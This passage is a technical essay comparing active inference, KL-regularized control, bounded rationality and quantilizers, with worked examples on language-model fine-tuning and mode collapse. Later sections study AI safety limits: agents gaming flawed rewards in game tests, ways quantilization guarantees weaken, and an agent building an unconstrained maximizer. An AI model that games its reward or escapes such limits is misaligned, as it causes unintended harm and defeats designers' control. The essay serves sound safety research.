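A reward can be highest at a moderate value, so maximizing it doesn't always mean seeking as much as possible of something. If the reward R is minus the squared distance from 37°C, then C ∝ exp(βR) is a bell curve centred on 37°C with a standard deviation of 1/√(2β). Raising β from 2 to 50 reduces the standard deviation from the earlier example's 0.5°C to 0.1°C without moving the centre.

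Da Costa and colleagues illustrate the limit with a curve of this kind, in which a broad hump in the middle of a range turns into a spike. Their agent can move the average of its predicted distribution but can't change the spread. If it can place that average anywhere, it will aim for the centre of the hump at every β, so sharpness doesn't affect its choice. Sharpness matters when the agent can also control the spread, or has to trade off its temperature against something else.

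Suppose the set point is a single state with a reward of 1, and every other state has a reward of 0. The expected reward is then the probability of being at the set point, and a sharp C makes the agent maximize that probability. With only two states, "at the set point" and "elsewhere", the agent's ideal probability of being elsewhere is 1/(1 + e^β).

| β | Chance of being elsewhere under C |
|---|---|
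| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.005% |
| 20 | 0.0000002% |

The tolerance shrinks exponentially as β increases, so a fairly modest increase can remove nearly all of it. An agent with a β of 20 still doesn't want a temperature of 40°C, but it values almost anything that makes 37°C more certain. A preferred range was supposed to limit this drive for security. A designer who wants a moderate agent therefore has to choose both a moderate peak and a β low enough to leave some tolerance.

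### Hard and soft goals in a grid

Torresan and colleagues tested how the sharpness of preferences affects agents that must learn where their actions lead. Each agent started in the top left corner of the nine-square grid and had to reach the bottom right corner. It always knew which square it was on but had no record of its past actions. It compared 256 plans of four moves each, of which only six reached the goal.

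The experiment varied both whether goals were hard or soft and whether the agent had goal shaping. An agent with goal shaping had a separate preference distribution C for each time step, which together specified a route square by square. The other agents had one fixed distribution for the whole episode. Torresan and colleagues ran ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

| Preferences | Result |
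|---|---|
| Hard, shaped | All ten agents reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards |
| Soft, shaped | Slower to learn, with occasional failures even after the main learning phase |
| Soft, unshaped | 15% of time steps at the goal |
| Hard, unshaped | 14.2% of time steps at the goal |

The goal is four moves away and an episode has five time steps, so even a perfect agent would spend only 20% of its time there. The last two figures therefore correspond to success in about 75% and 71% of episodes. With ten agents in each group, this difference is too small to show that soft goals are better, and Torresan and colleagues call it marginal.

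Hard goals clearly helped only when the agent also had a route to follow. Without one, the agent came to rate some failing plans above successful ones. Torresan and colleagues trace this to the entropy in the risk term. An agent that has rarely tried a plan is unsure where it leads, so its predictions are spread out. A spread-out prediction is closer to a sharp preference distribution C than a confident prediction of the wrong square is.

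The formula for G shows how strong this effect can be. If the goal square has a reward of 1 and the others 0, a familiar route that spends three steps on the wrong squares and one on the goal scores β. An unfamiliar plan, for which the agent thinks all nine squares equally likely at every step, has an expected reward of 4/9 and an entropy of 4 ln 9, or 8.79, so it scores 4β/9 + 8.79. The familiar route scores higher only if β is above 15.8, which means that C must give the goal about 99.9999% of the probability, and even 99.9% would not be enough. Real agents usually know something about a plan they have rarely tried, so the threshold in the experiment was probably lower.

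Unlike the entropy of a coin toss, this entropy reflects the agent's ignorance, and it goes away when the agent tries the plan. Torresan and colleagues therefore describe risk as containing an implicit drive to explore. They also suggest limiting the mistake with soft goals, which give some credit to squares near the target. The agents were also partly protected because they added up the probabilities of all plans recommending each action, so the six successful plans together often outweighed a failing plan that scored better than any one of them.

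The agents with goal shaping succeeded, but at the expense of learning what their actions did. Those with hard goals settled on one route, while the agents without shaping eventually found all six. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the agents without shaping might cope better if something blocked a path, but they didn't test this. If they are right, the agents that looked most like maximizers in this grid could do worse in a changing one.

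### How sharp are preferences in practice?

Researchers often choose preferences sharp enough to make matching and maximizing hard to tell apart. Torresan and colleagues cite four earlier grid-world studies that used hard goals and one, *Sophisticated Inference*, that used soft ones. In the FrozenLake comparison, the frisbee was e⁸ (about 3,000) times as probable as the hole under the preference distribution C.

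*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* gives a far more extreme example. One upper arm of a T-shaped maze pays $1,000 per step, the other costs $1,000, and the agent doesn't know at first which is which. The example uses the dollar amounts directly as log preferences (with the signs reversed in print), so C makes the winning arm e¹⁰⁰⁰ times as probable as a neutral location. No entropy term in a small maze could be large enough to offset a preference that strong.

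The paper argues that this agent will avoid guessing at an arm because it is averse to risk. That doesn't follow from the stated preferences. Waiting in the middle and guessing have the same average log preference, zero. The agent's predictions before it moves are also equally uncertain, since under either plan it gives each arm a 50% chance of having the money. The two plans therefore have equal risk. When C is proportional to exp(βR), a sharp agent, like an ordinary maximizer, cares about the average reward and is just as willing to gamble. The designer has to give losses extra weight to make it cautious. The paper grants that a reward maximizer would also avoid guessing if the loss counted as $1,001.

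*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) measures how much the extra terms matter at realistic reward scales. Its agents maximize reward plus the information they expect to gain, with rewards entered directly as log preferences. In the Tiger problem, a standard test, the agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it. The agent loses 100 points for opening the tiger's door and earns 10 for opening the other. Listening subtracts 1 point and indicates the tiger's location correctly 85% of the time.

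With two possible states, all the information in an episode is worth at most ln 2, or 0.69 points, while the doors differ by 110 points. The active inference agent averaged 5.23 points and an otherwise identical reward maximizer averaged 5.15, a difference within the margin of error. Both picked the right door 99.5% of the time.

The two agents differ more when the stakes are lower or there is more to learn. In a test with a milder penalty, the active inference agent gathered more information than would have maximized its reward. In another test, the agents inspected eight components for faults. The active inference agent diagnosed 87.9% of them correctly, compared with 73.0% for the reward maximizer, but scored 2.75 points lower (−20.60 against −17.85). The available information was worth up to 4.9 points, so a loss of this size is about what one would expect.

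The bonus, which is the term that separates active inference from reward maximization, can also increase reward. In a task where agents search a grid for valuable rocks, the active inference agent scored 19.57 on the version with eight rocks, and the reward maximizer scored 11.75. Both agents could plan only a few steps ahead, so the bonus probably led the active inference agent to make checks whose benefits came after those steps.

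The weight on information is fixed, but if the designer multiplies every reward by ten, information counts for a tenth as much relative to reward. The reward scale therefore plays the same role as β. Cooper and Velasquez present the fixed weight as an advantage because nobody has to tune it, but the designer still has to choose the reward scale, and active inference provides no rule for choosing it. If the agent wanders or gives up too much reward for information, the designer can fix the problem by sharpening its preferences, and each such fix brings the agent closer to a reward maximizer.

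## Is this the same as KL-regularized control and bounded rationality?

A designer can also start at the other end, with a reward maximizer, and charge it for departing from its default behaviour. Engineers call this method KL-regularized control, and developers of language models often use it for fine-tuning. The agent has a reference policy, which gives the probability of each action by default, and it looks for the policy π that maximizes

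E[R] − λ KL[π || reference]

where E is the average over the actions that π produces and λ is the penalty strength. At λ = 0 the agent is an ordinary maximizer, and at a very large λ it hardly departs from its defaults. (Many papers call this weight β, although it works in the opposite direction to preference sharpness.)

### A penalized maximizer matches a distribution

The best policy has a simple form:

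π*(a) = reference(a) × exp(R(a)/λ) / Z

Here Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check that this policy is the best, solve the formula for the reward, which gives R(a) = λ ln π*(a) − λ ln reference(a) + λ ln Z, and put the result into the objective. The terms in ln reference(a) cancel, leaving

E[R] − λ KL[π || reference] = −λ KL[π || π*] + λ ln Z

The last term is the same for every policy. Maximizing the penalized reward is therefore the same as minimizing the KL divergence from π*.

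Suppose a student eats lunch in the canteen (reward 1) on 80% of days, in a café (reward 2) on 15% and in a restaurant (reward 3) on 5%.

| λ | Canteen | Café | Restaurant | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 80% | 15% | 5% | 1.25 |
| 5 | 75.6% | 17.3% | 7.1% | 1.31 |
| 1 | 50.7% | 25.9% | 23.4% | 1.73 |
| 0.2 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 2.98 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3 |

At λ = 1, the highest possible score is ln Z, or 1.456. A student who never changes their habits scores 1.25, and one who always goes to the restaurant scores 3 − ln 20, or 0.004. These scores fall short of the maximum by 0.206 and 1.451, which equal the two students' KL divergences from the target.

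If the reference policy gives every action the same probability, π* is proportional to exp(R/λ). This is the formula for turning a reward into a preference distribution C, with sharpness β = 1/λ. Any other reference policy also builds the agent's defaults into the target.

The formula for π* also has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(R/λ) as the evidence. Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley made this point about language models in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). Buckley had also worked with Millidge and Seth on the distinction between the evidence and divergence objectives, so the two literatures have overlapped for some time.

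### Actions and outcomes

A penalized maximizer is not yet an active inference agent, because the penalty applies to actions, while C is a distribution over outcomes. The two objectives coincide if:

- each action has one certain outcome, which the agent observes, and no two actions lead to the same outcome;
- the agent chooses its own odds and scores the resulting mixture as a whole; and
- C is proportional to reference × exp(R/λ).

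An action and its outcome then always have the same probability, so it doesn't matter which of them the divergence compares.

If two actions lead to B, the penalized agent chooses B too often, just as the sampling agent does when it has two plans for B. The designer can prevent this by halving the reference probability of each action.

A deeper difference arises when the world is random. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, show that applying the penalty to the agent's whole model, including states and observations as well as actions, leaves only the divergence between the two distributions of actions. The other terms cancel because the agent can change what it does but not how the world responds. The penalized agent therefore gets no credit for choosing an action with an uncertain result.

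Gottwald and Braun also compare several ways of acting on a desired distribution. We can apply these to the agent whose C assigns 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B. It must choose between a guaranteed A and a 70/30 lottery, and it has no default preference for either.

| Rule | Chance of taking the guaranteed A |
|---|---|
| Maximize E[ln C] with a KL penalty on actions, λ = 1 | 56% |
| Treat C(o) as the chance that outcome o counts as a success, and infer the action from success | 55% |
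| Draw a goal from C, and infer the action from the goal | 41% |
| Sample a plan according to its risk, γ = 1 | 41% |

Rules that reward good outcomes tend to favor A, while rules for matching C tend to favor the lottery. Gottwald and Braun point out a flaw in drawing a goal from C, which is that the agent picks the goal without considering whether it can reach it. Inferring the action from success, an approach called control as inference, avoids this flaw.

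KL control, which Emanuel Todorov developed in 2006 and Bert Kappen, Vicenç Gómez and Manfred Opper later extended, removes the gap between actions and outcomes by assuming that the controller sets the probabilities of the next state directly. The controller is penalized for changing them from what they would be without control. Its target distribution gives each whole path a probability equal to the path's uncontrolled probability × exp(−cost/λ), divided by a constant. De Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, describe KL control as expected free energy without its information-seeking terms, which leaves only risk. KL control works when the controller can set the next-state probabilities, but a gambler can decide only whether to roll a die, not how it lands.

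In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the reference policy is uniform, so the agent maximizes reward plus λ times the entropy of its actions. Other reference policies can be more useful. *Decision, Inference, and Information* (Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré, 2025) gives the example of Cicero, an AI that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. Its developers used a reference policy learned from human play, so Cicero could improve by playing against itself while still following human conventions.

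### The habit prior

Active inference also has a reference policy of its own. It is a prior distribution over plans, usually written E, which represents what the agent tends to do out of habit. With this prior, the agent chooses plans with probability

P(plan) ∝ habit(plan) × exp(−γG(plan))

Sweeney and colleagues derive this formula by minimizing the average G plus 1/γ times the KL divergence from the habit prior. This minimization is KL-regularized control with −G as the reward and 1/γ as the penalty strength. The divergence inside G measures how far the agent's predicted outcomes are from its preferences, while the second divergence measures how far its choice of plans is from its habits. If all plans are equally habitual, the formula reduces to the sampling rule used earlier.

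Habits can outweigh preferences. Suppose the agent with C at 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B can have either one for certain, and has a habit of choosing B 90% of the time. It chooses A only 21% of the time at γ = 1 and 77% of the time at γ = 4, so it doesn't reproduce C in either case. At γ = 1 the agent still scores both plans and scores A higher, though an onlooker might mistake it for a satisficer because it usually settles for B.

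Sweeney and colleagues also describe agents that learn the habit prior by counting their own past actions. In a stable environment, the prior approaches the agent's average behaviour. The agent is then penalized only for tailoring its actions to the situation, so doing the same thing every day is not penalized.

This makes the agent less moderate if it keeps facing the same choice. Suppose it starts with no habit, uses γ = 1, and after each choice replaces its habit prior with the probabilities it just used. Its chance of choosing A rises from 70% to 84%, 93% and 97%, as if its plan precision had risen from 1 to 4. If it instead learns the prior by counting past actions, the drift is slower but doesn't stop, because the prior settles only when all the plans still in use have the same G. An agent whose outcomes match C at first therefore ends up producing only C's most probable outcome.

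### Is the penalty a cost of thinking?

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun proposed a theory of bounded rationality in which the KL divergence is a penalty on deliberation. Before deliberating, a decision-maker has a default probability of choosing each option. Deliberation changes these probabilities by ruling options out, and the penalty grows as they move further from the defaults. The decision-maker maximizes expected utility minus this penalty, which gives the formula for π* again.

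Gottwald and Braun, one of whom is assessing his own theory, explain why the cost should be a KL divergence. It is the only measure that gives a decision the same total cost whether one makes it in a single step or in several. For example, picking one of eight equally likely options has a cost of ln 8, or 2.079. Halving the set has a cost of ln 2, or 0.693, so doing it three times gives the same total. If habit already gives the option a probability of 90%, the cost of settling on it is only 0.105.

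A simple search shows how this could correspond to real effort. Suppose the student thinks of places for lunch one at a time, with probabilities set by habit, and knows that no lunch has a reward above 3. For each place, they draw a random number u between 0 and 1, and accept the place if its reward is at least 3 + λ ln u. Otherwise they think again. The place they accept follows the distribution π* exactly.

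This student's aspiration level varies at random and averages λ below the best possible reward. The student considers an average of 1.4 suggestions when λ is 5, 4.7 when it is 1, and 19.6 when it is 0.2. This is close to Simon's satisficer, because a less demanding student saves effort by considering fewer suggestions.

But another student could work out the value of every lunch in town, calculate π*, and then pick a place at random with those probabilities. This student does all the work of maximizing but deliberately doesn't maximize. Both students choose each lunch with the same probability, so we can't tell from choice probabilities of this form whether someone is limiting their effort. To find out, we would need to measure something like thinking time, and Gottwald and Braun note that experiments can relate the abstract cost to reaction and planning times.

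They also raise several problems with the theory. The divergence depends only on where deliberation starts and ends, not on the steps in between, so it can't be used to decide how to trade time against memory or energy. Finding the best compromise between utility and cost may also be harder than the original problem, and if that calculation has a cost too, the agent faces an infinite regress. One response is to treat the theory as a standard of comparison, without supposing that people calculate the costs. Ortega and Braun have suggested another, which Sweeney and colleagues describe as a game against Nature, where Nature privately sets the cost of further thought and can stop the agent at any time.

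### Bounding the evidence

In *The anatomy of choice*, Friston and colleagues offer an account of bounded rationality based on active inference, and call it a special case of Ortega and Braun's. Their starting point is model evidence, which is the probability that the agent's model of the world gives to what it observes. Calculating this exactly is often impractical, so the agent minimizes a quantity called variational free energy:

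F = −ln(evidence) + KL[approximate beliefs || exact beliefs]

The divergence can't be negative, so F is never lower than −ln(evidence). Friston and colleagues say a perfectly rational agent minimizes −ln(evidence), while a boundedly rational one minimizes F.

A game of 16 steps, in which the agent receives offers and decides when to accept one, illustrates the problem. With five hidden states and two possible actions at each step, representing every combination would take 10¹⁶ numbers, more than there are synapses in the brain. The agent saves computation by treating some uncertainties as independent and by considering only plans that accept an offer exactly once, which leaves 16 plans instead of 65,536.

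However, the KL divergence in Ortega and Braun's theory measures how far thinking has moved the agent from its defaults, so it grows as the agent thinks more. The KL divergence in the formula for F should instead shrink with more thinking, because it measures the error that remains when the agent hasn't done the full calculation.

The connection Friston and colleagues have in mind comes from writing F another way:

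F = KL[approximate beliefs || prior beliefs] − E[ln P(observations | hidden causes)]

This has the same form as a deliberation cost minus an expected utility, with λ = 1. But the beliefs that minimize it are the exact Bayesian posterior, which an agent with unlimited computing power would also choose, so their divergence from the prior isn't evidence of limited effort. Gottwald and Braun likewise conclude that the two kinds of free energy are distinct, although algebra can turn one into the other. One describes a compromise between competing aims, and the other is a tool for calculating or approximating a distribution.

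De Vries and colleagues add to each plan's score a penalty for poor approximation. Suppose a vehicle has five milliseconds to choose a plan. It can predict the results of each plan only roughly, and the penalty counts against plans whose results it predicts badly. Their proposed method can also stop at any moment and return its current answer. This comes closer to a theory of limited effort, though the paper has no simulations showing how such an agent would behave.

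Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, takes the opposite route, from economics to active inference. Kuhn starts with an expected utility maximizer and limits how far the distribution of outcomes may move from a prior distribution. The best distribution under this limit becomes the agent's preference distribution. When the agent observes states directly, the result is active inference's risk formula. With an imperfect sensor, the two objectives differ by the ambiguity term.

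The derivation requires the target to be the same for every action, and Kuhn assumes that it is. More importantly, the limit applies to outcomes, not to how much the agent thinks. To score a plan, this agent must predict the whole distribution of outcomes and compare it with the target, which takes at least as much computation as calculating expected utility. Kuhn acknowledges that the paper does not address computational efficiency.

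The resulting agent also doesn't have to be cautious. In one of Kuhn's examples, a paraglider can attempt a 1 km mountain with a 60% chance of success or a 1.5 km mountain with a 40% chance, and failure means falling into a chasm. If reward equals height, both plans have an expected reward of 0.6 and an entropy of 0.673, so an active inference agent with β = 1 is indifferent. An expected utility maximizer with diminishing marginal utility for height picks the 1 km mountain.

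One way to separate these ideas is to ask what would happen if computing were free.

| Feature | What it does | Effect of free computing |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberation cost | Limits effort, if the agent really searches outwards from its defaults | The agent becomes a maximizer |
| Approximate beliefs and a short list of plans | Limits effort | Predictions become exact and the agent considers every plan |
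| Finite plan precision | Softens the choice after the agent has scored the plans | None, if precision stays the same |
| Preference distribution C | Determines which predictions score best | None |

Even with unlimited computing power, the agent with C at 0.7 and 0.3 would turn down a guaranteed A in favor of the 70/30 lottery. Gottwald and Braun suggest that a broad preference distribution might come from a satisficer who accepts a wide range of outcomes. That may explain where C comes from, but the agent still tries to match C's proportions.

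### What the penalty does to language models

When developers fine-tune a language model on a reward, the reference policy is usually the model as it was before fine-tuning. An action is a complete answer, so each action is its own outcome, and the penalized objective does match a distribution of outcomes. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025, later published at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026) examines what the target looks like at the settings developers use.

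When we compare two answers, Z cancels:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = reference(y₁)/reference(y₂) × exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂))/λ)

A common value of λ is 0.001. If the original model gives two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 0.1, the target distribution makes the better one e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, times as likely. The other answer still has a positive probability, but nobody would ever see it. The preference sharpness β is 1,000 here, so this distribution matcher is in practice a maximizer.

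With a weaker reward or a stronger penalty, the reference policy has more influence on the target. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, one answer had a reward of 0.75, and another had a reward of 1 but was about 6.7 times rarer under the reference policy. The formula predicts that the target will start to favour the better answer when the penalty weight λ falls below 0.132. The trained policies switched somewhere between 0.15 and 0.10.

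If two answers have the same reward, the target keeps the original ratio of their probabilities whatever the value of λ. This matters because many tasks, such as mathematics problems, give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the original model gave one correct answer 15 times as often as another, the ideal fine-tuned model will too.

KL-regularized control comes closest to satisficing in this pass-or-fail case. As λ approaches zero, the target becomes the reference policy restricted to correct answers. Someone who tried answers as they came to mind and stopped at the first correct one would produce the same distribution. They would be indifferent among correct answers, and their habits would determine which one they gave.

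GX-Chen and colleagues regard this as a fault, because they want models to produce a variety of good answers, for example when looking for new drugs. Their fix changes the rewards of all answers that reach a threshold. It takes the good answer z that the reference policy favours most, and gives every other good answer y a reward of

R(z) + λ(ln reference(z) − ln reference(y))

In the formula for π*, reference(y) now cancels for good answers, so they all have the same probability, like the ten acceptable thermometer readings in the preference distribution. The agent therefore tries to spread its answers evenly over the good ones. Answers below the threshold keep their ordinary rewards. The fix also gives the largest bonuses to the rarest answers, so an answer that passes the threshold by mistake becomes as likely as a good one.

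GX-Chen and colleagues first tried this on a small language model that earned a reward of 1 for producing either the number 1 or the number 2. With the ordinary penalty, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers in all but one of the runs. With the fix, the model produced both about equally often in many runs and still got the format right.

In a creative writing test, the fix raised the average number of distinct kinds of answer from 3.88 to 4.14 or 4.62, depending on the direction of the KL penalty. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the larger gain is distinguishable from noise. The fine-tuned models also scored higher with a second reward model that was not used in training. In drug discovery, the method found 4% to 12% more high-reward molecules than a leading algorithm, with about the same broad structural variety.

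### Why models lose more variety than the formula predicts

The target distribution can't fully explain the results of the runs with the numbers 1 and 2. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the ideal policy would have kept the original model's ratio between them. Instead, nearly every run settled on a single number, sometimes 2, which was less likely under the original model.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, blame the order of the distributions in the KL divergence. They argue that minimizing KL[π || π*] lets a policy ignore parts of the target, whereas KL[π* || π] would heavily penalize leaving any out. GX-Chen and colleagues had already argued that the order matters mainly for inflexible policies, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A flexible policy can reduce the divergence to zero in either order.

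Li and colleagues tested their idea on hard optimization problems, such as finding short routes. Their method scored 43.9% on a measure of solution quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, a standard training algorithm. But the method adds a new target for each batch of sampled answers and measures the distance from it by squared error, so the improvement doesn't show that the order of the KL divergence caused the problem.

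*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) looks instead at the individual steps of training. When an algorithm maximizes expected reward, how much it adjusts an outcome's probability depends on the outcome's advantage over the average and on its current probability. If two outcomes are equally good but one is more common, the more common one gets a larger increase, which widens the gap between them. A KL penalty counteracts this, but a weak one may not be enough.

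As a remedy, Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by its current frequency. In their idealized model, the outcomes then settle at probabilities proportional to their rewards. On a grid with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one, while the modified version found all four and cut the distance from the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. This change in how the algorithm learns from rewards turned it from one built to maximize reward into one that reproduces a distribution.

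Random error during training can also reduce variety. Suppose a model gives two correct answers equally often, so the entropy of its choice is 0.693. Each round of training uses a limited sample of answers, which by chance might move the split to 55/45 in either direction. Averaged over the two directions, each answer's probability is still 50%, but the entropy falls to 0.688 in both cases. The model draws its next sample from the new split, so the errors can accumulate.

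Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* that such noise reduces expected entropy under certain conditions. They also trained models repeatedly on the models' own answers. When every answer received the same reward, variety declined. When every answer received the same penalty, the drops were rare but large.

Huang and colleagues then designed a penalty that lets the model become correct more often and only penalizes changes in how often it gives one correct answer relative to another. They tested this by fine-tuning a small model on mathematics problems. Over 20 passes through the problems, the model trained with this penalty was consistently more accurate than one trained with an ordinary KL penalty that preserved about as much variety among correct answers.

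## Does a preference distribution limit harm the way a quantilizer does?

Designers use a KL penalty to keep an agent close to behaviour that people already trust. The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 workshop paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has the same purpose but sets a different kind of limit. Taylor was concerned that a utility function may leave out things its designers care about. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper*, gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

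### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer starts from a reference policy, such as the probability that a person would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the reference policy's probability, and draws an action at random from what remains. At q = 1 it imitates the reference policy. As q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer, though only over actions that the reference policy sometimes takes.

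The student in the earlier example eats in the canteen on 80% of days (reward 1), in a café on 15% (reward 2) and in a restaurant on 5% (reward 3). With q = 0.1, the restaurant and the café each fill half of the top tenth, so the student goes to each half the time and never to the canteen. The restaurant is now ten times as likely as before, and the café about 3.3 times as likely.

A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a short proof. If an action lies wholly inside the top fraction, the quantilizer divides its original probability by q. If an action is on the boundary, like the café, the quantilizer divides only the part of its probability inside the top fraction by q, so the result is less than 1/q times the original. Every action below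 the boundary gets zero probability.

MIRI describes quantilization as a formalization of satisficing. Like Simon's simplest chooser, a quantilizer doesn't favour the better options among those that pass. But its threshold is relative, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 accepts only the top tenth of options, whether all of them are good enough or all are terrible.

### What the limit guarantees

Suppose each action has a cost that the utility function omits, and that this cost is never negative. Since the quantilizer's probability for an action a, written Q(a) here, is at most reference(a)/q,

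Σ Q(a) × cost(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ reference(a) × cost(a)

With q = 0.1, a quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times that of the reference policy. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the harms are or which actions cause them.

Taylor also proved that a quantilizer has the highest expected utility of any strategy that never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. A strategy that exceeds this limit for even one action has a worse guarantee, because all the hidden harm might come from that action. For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions and we know only that their average harm is at most 1. One action might cause 1,000 units of harm and the rest none. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses that action with a probability of at most 1%, so its expected harm is at most 10. A maximizer might choose it every time and cause 1,000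 units of harm.

The guarantee depends on hidden effects being harmful. Carey extends it to cases where they can also be beneficial, up to some maximum, but the guarantee is then weaker. Suppose 90% of a person's actions each have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other 10% each have a hidden harm of 9, so the average hidden effect is zero. If the harmful actions score highest on the utility function, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes only those and causes a harm of 9 every time.

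If hidden benefits and costs both have no limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If the costs have a limit but the benefits don't, Carey proves that either imitating or maximizing gives the best guarantee, so a quantilizer is never the best choice. Quantilization therefore suits tasks where people's ordinary behaviour is fairly safe and the main danger is an unusual action that does great damage.

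### Weaknesses

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. The pick is probably fine, while an agent that optimizes hard might end up choosing among only bad apples. The essay also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. If it comes from people, their mistakes carry over into the guarantee. Suppose those people cause a serious accident in 5% of attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could then cause one in up to half its attempts, and with q = 0.05 it could cause one in every attempt.

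Choosing q is also hard. *Embedded Agency* warns that lowering q seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly suddenly. Suppose one of 1,000 equally likely actions is disastrous but scores 10 on a flawed utility measure, while the other actions' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| q | Average score of the harmless actions it may take | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.1% |
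| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.996 | 10% |
| 0.001 | None left | 100% |

Going from 0.1 to 0.01 gains less than 0.05 points on the harmless actions and makes the disaster ten times as likely. But a designer who looks only at the flawed measure sees the total average rise from 1.04 to 1.90, and may go below 0.01.

Repeated use weakens the guarantee much faster. Suppose an accident requires ten particular actions in a row, each with a probability of 5% under the reference policy, so it happens about once in ten trillion attempts. An agent that quantilizes at every step with q = 0.1 can raise the probability of each action to 50%, and the probability of the accident to about one in 1,000.

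The agent can avoid this by ranking whole sequences of actions and quantilizing once, which keeps the probability of the accident below one in a trillion. But then it can't be much more capable than the people it learns from. With q = 0.1, it achieves what they would achieve on their best attempt in ten. If they would succeed at a task once in a million attempts, it will succeed at most once in 100,000.

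*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an agent that also makes a single random choice, in a setting where the rewards it observes in some states are false. The agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward passes a threshold, and stays there. If 1% of states are corrupt, the best threshold is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. If at least a tenth of all states pass, no more than a tenth of those can be corrupt, so the agent's average true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A maximizer might settle in a corrupt state and get no true reward. The method assumes that the agent can safely visit every state once, which is false if one is fatal.

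A quantilizer might also build a different kind of agent. Armstrong's satisficer had a reason to turn itself into a maximizer. MIRI replies that a quantilizer is unlikely to do so if handing decisions to a maximizer would be very unusual under the reference policy, but *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents. Both points are correct. The chance of building a maximizer is at most 1/q times the chance under the reference policy, which is more reassuring if that policy describes a shopkeeper's behavior than if it describes an AI developer's.

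### Tests on games

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a car had to get out of a valley but earned reward for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but earned reward for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey assumed the designer did not want this.

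The quantilizers learned from 901, 3,835 and 380 recorded human attempts respectively, imitating only those that scored highest on the flawed reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents scored well on the flawed reward in all three tasks but badly on the real one. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than these agents on the real reward in every task.

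The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. The robot with q = 0.01 clearly beat an agent that imitated all the attempts, but robots with a larger q were not much better than that agent, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers were somewhat worse. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, where the hidden effect could only be harmful. So most of the safety in these tests came from copying people, and selecting the best-scoring attempts clearly helped in only one task.

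### One disaster among a thousand actions

We can use the 1,000 actions above to compare a quantilizer with KL-regularized control, whose ideal policy is the reference policy weighted by exp(score/λ).

| Agent | Chance of disaster | Average flawed score | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 0.51 | 0 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1% | 1.04 | 2.30 |
| KL-regularized, λ = 1.43 | 43% | 4.6 | 2.30 |
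| KL-regularized, λ = 1 | 93% | 9.3 | 6.15 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 10 | 6.91 |

With λ = 1, the disaster's weight is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, while the other 999 actions have a combined weight of about 1,700, so the disaster has a 93% probability. The agent in the row above is exactly as far from the reference policy as the quantilizer is, measured by KL divergence, yet it is 43 times as likely to cause the disaster.

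The reason is that a quantilizer caps the largest probability ratio, while a KL divergence is an average of the logarithms of all the ratios. The quantilizer makes 100 actions ten times as likely, so the average is ln 10, or 2.30. The KL-regularized agent makes one action 430 times as likely, which contributes 0.43 × ln 430 = 2.61 to the average. The other actions all become less likely and together contribute −0.31, so the total is also 2.30.

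Because of the logarithm, a KL limit gives little extra protection against rarer disasters. The table shows the highest probability of disaster each kind of limit allows.

| Chance of disaster under the reference policy | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Any policy with a KL divergence of 2.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 43% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 20% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 million | 13% |

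How often a KL-regularized agent picks the disaster also depends on how high the disaster scores. If the disaster scored 1,000 instead of 10, the quantilizer would still pick it 1% of the time, because its choice depends only on how actions rank. The KL-regularized agent with λ = 1 would pick it almost every time.

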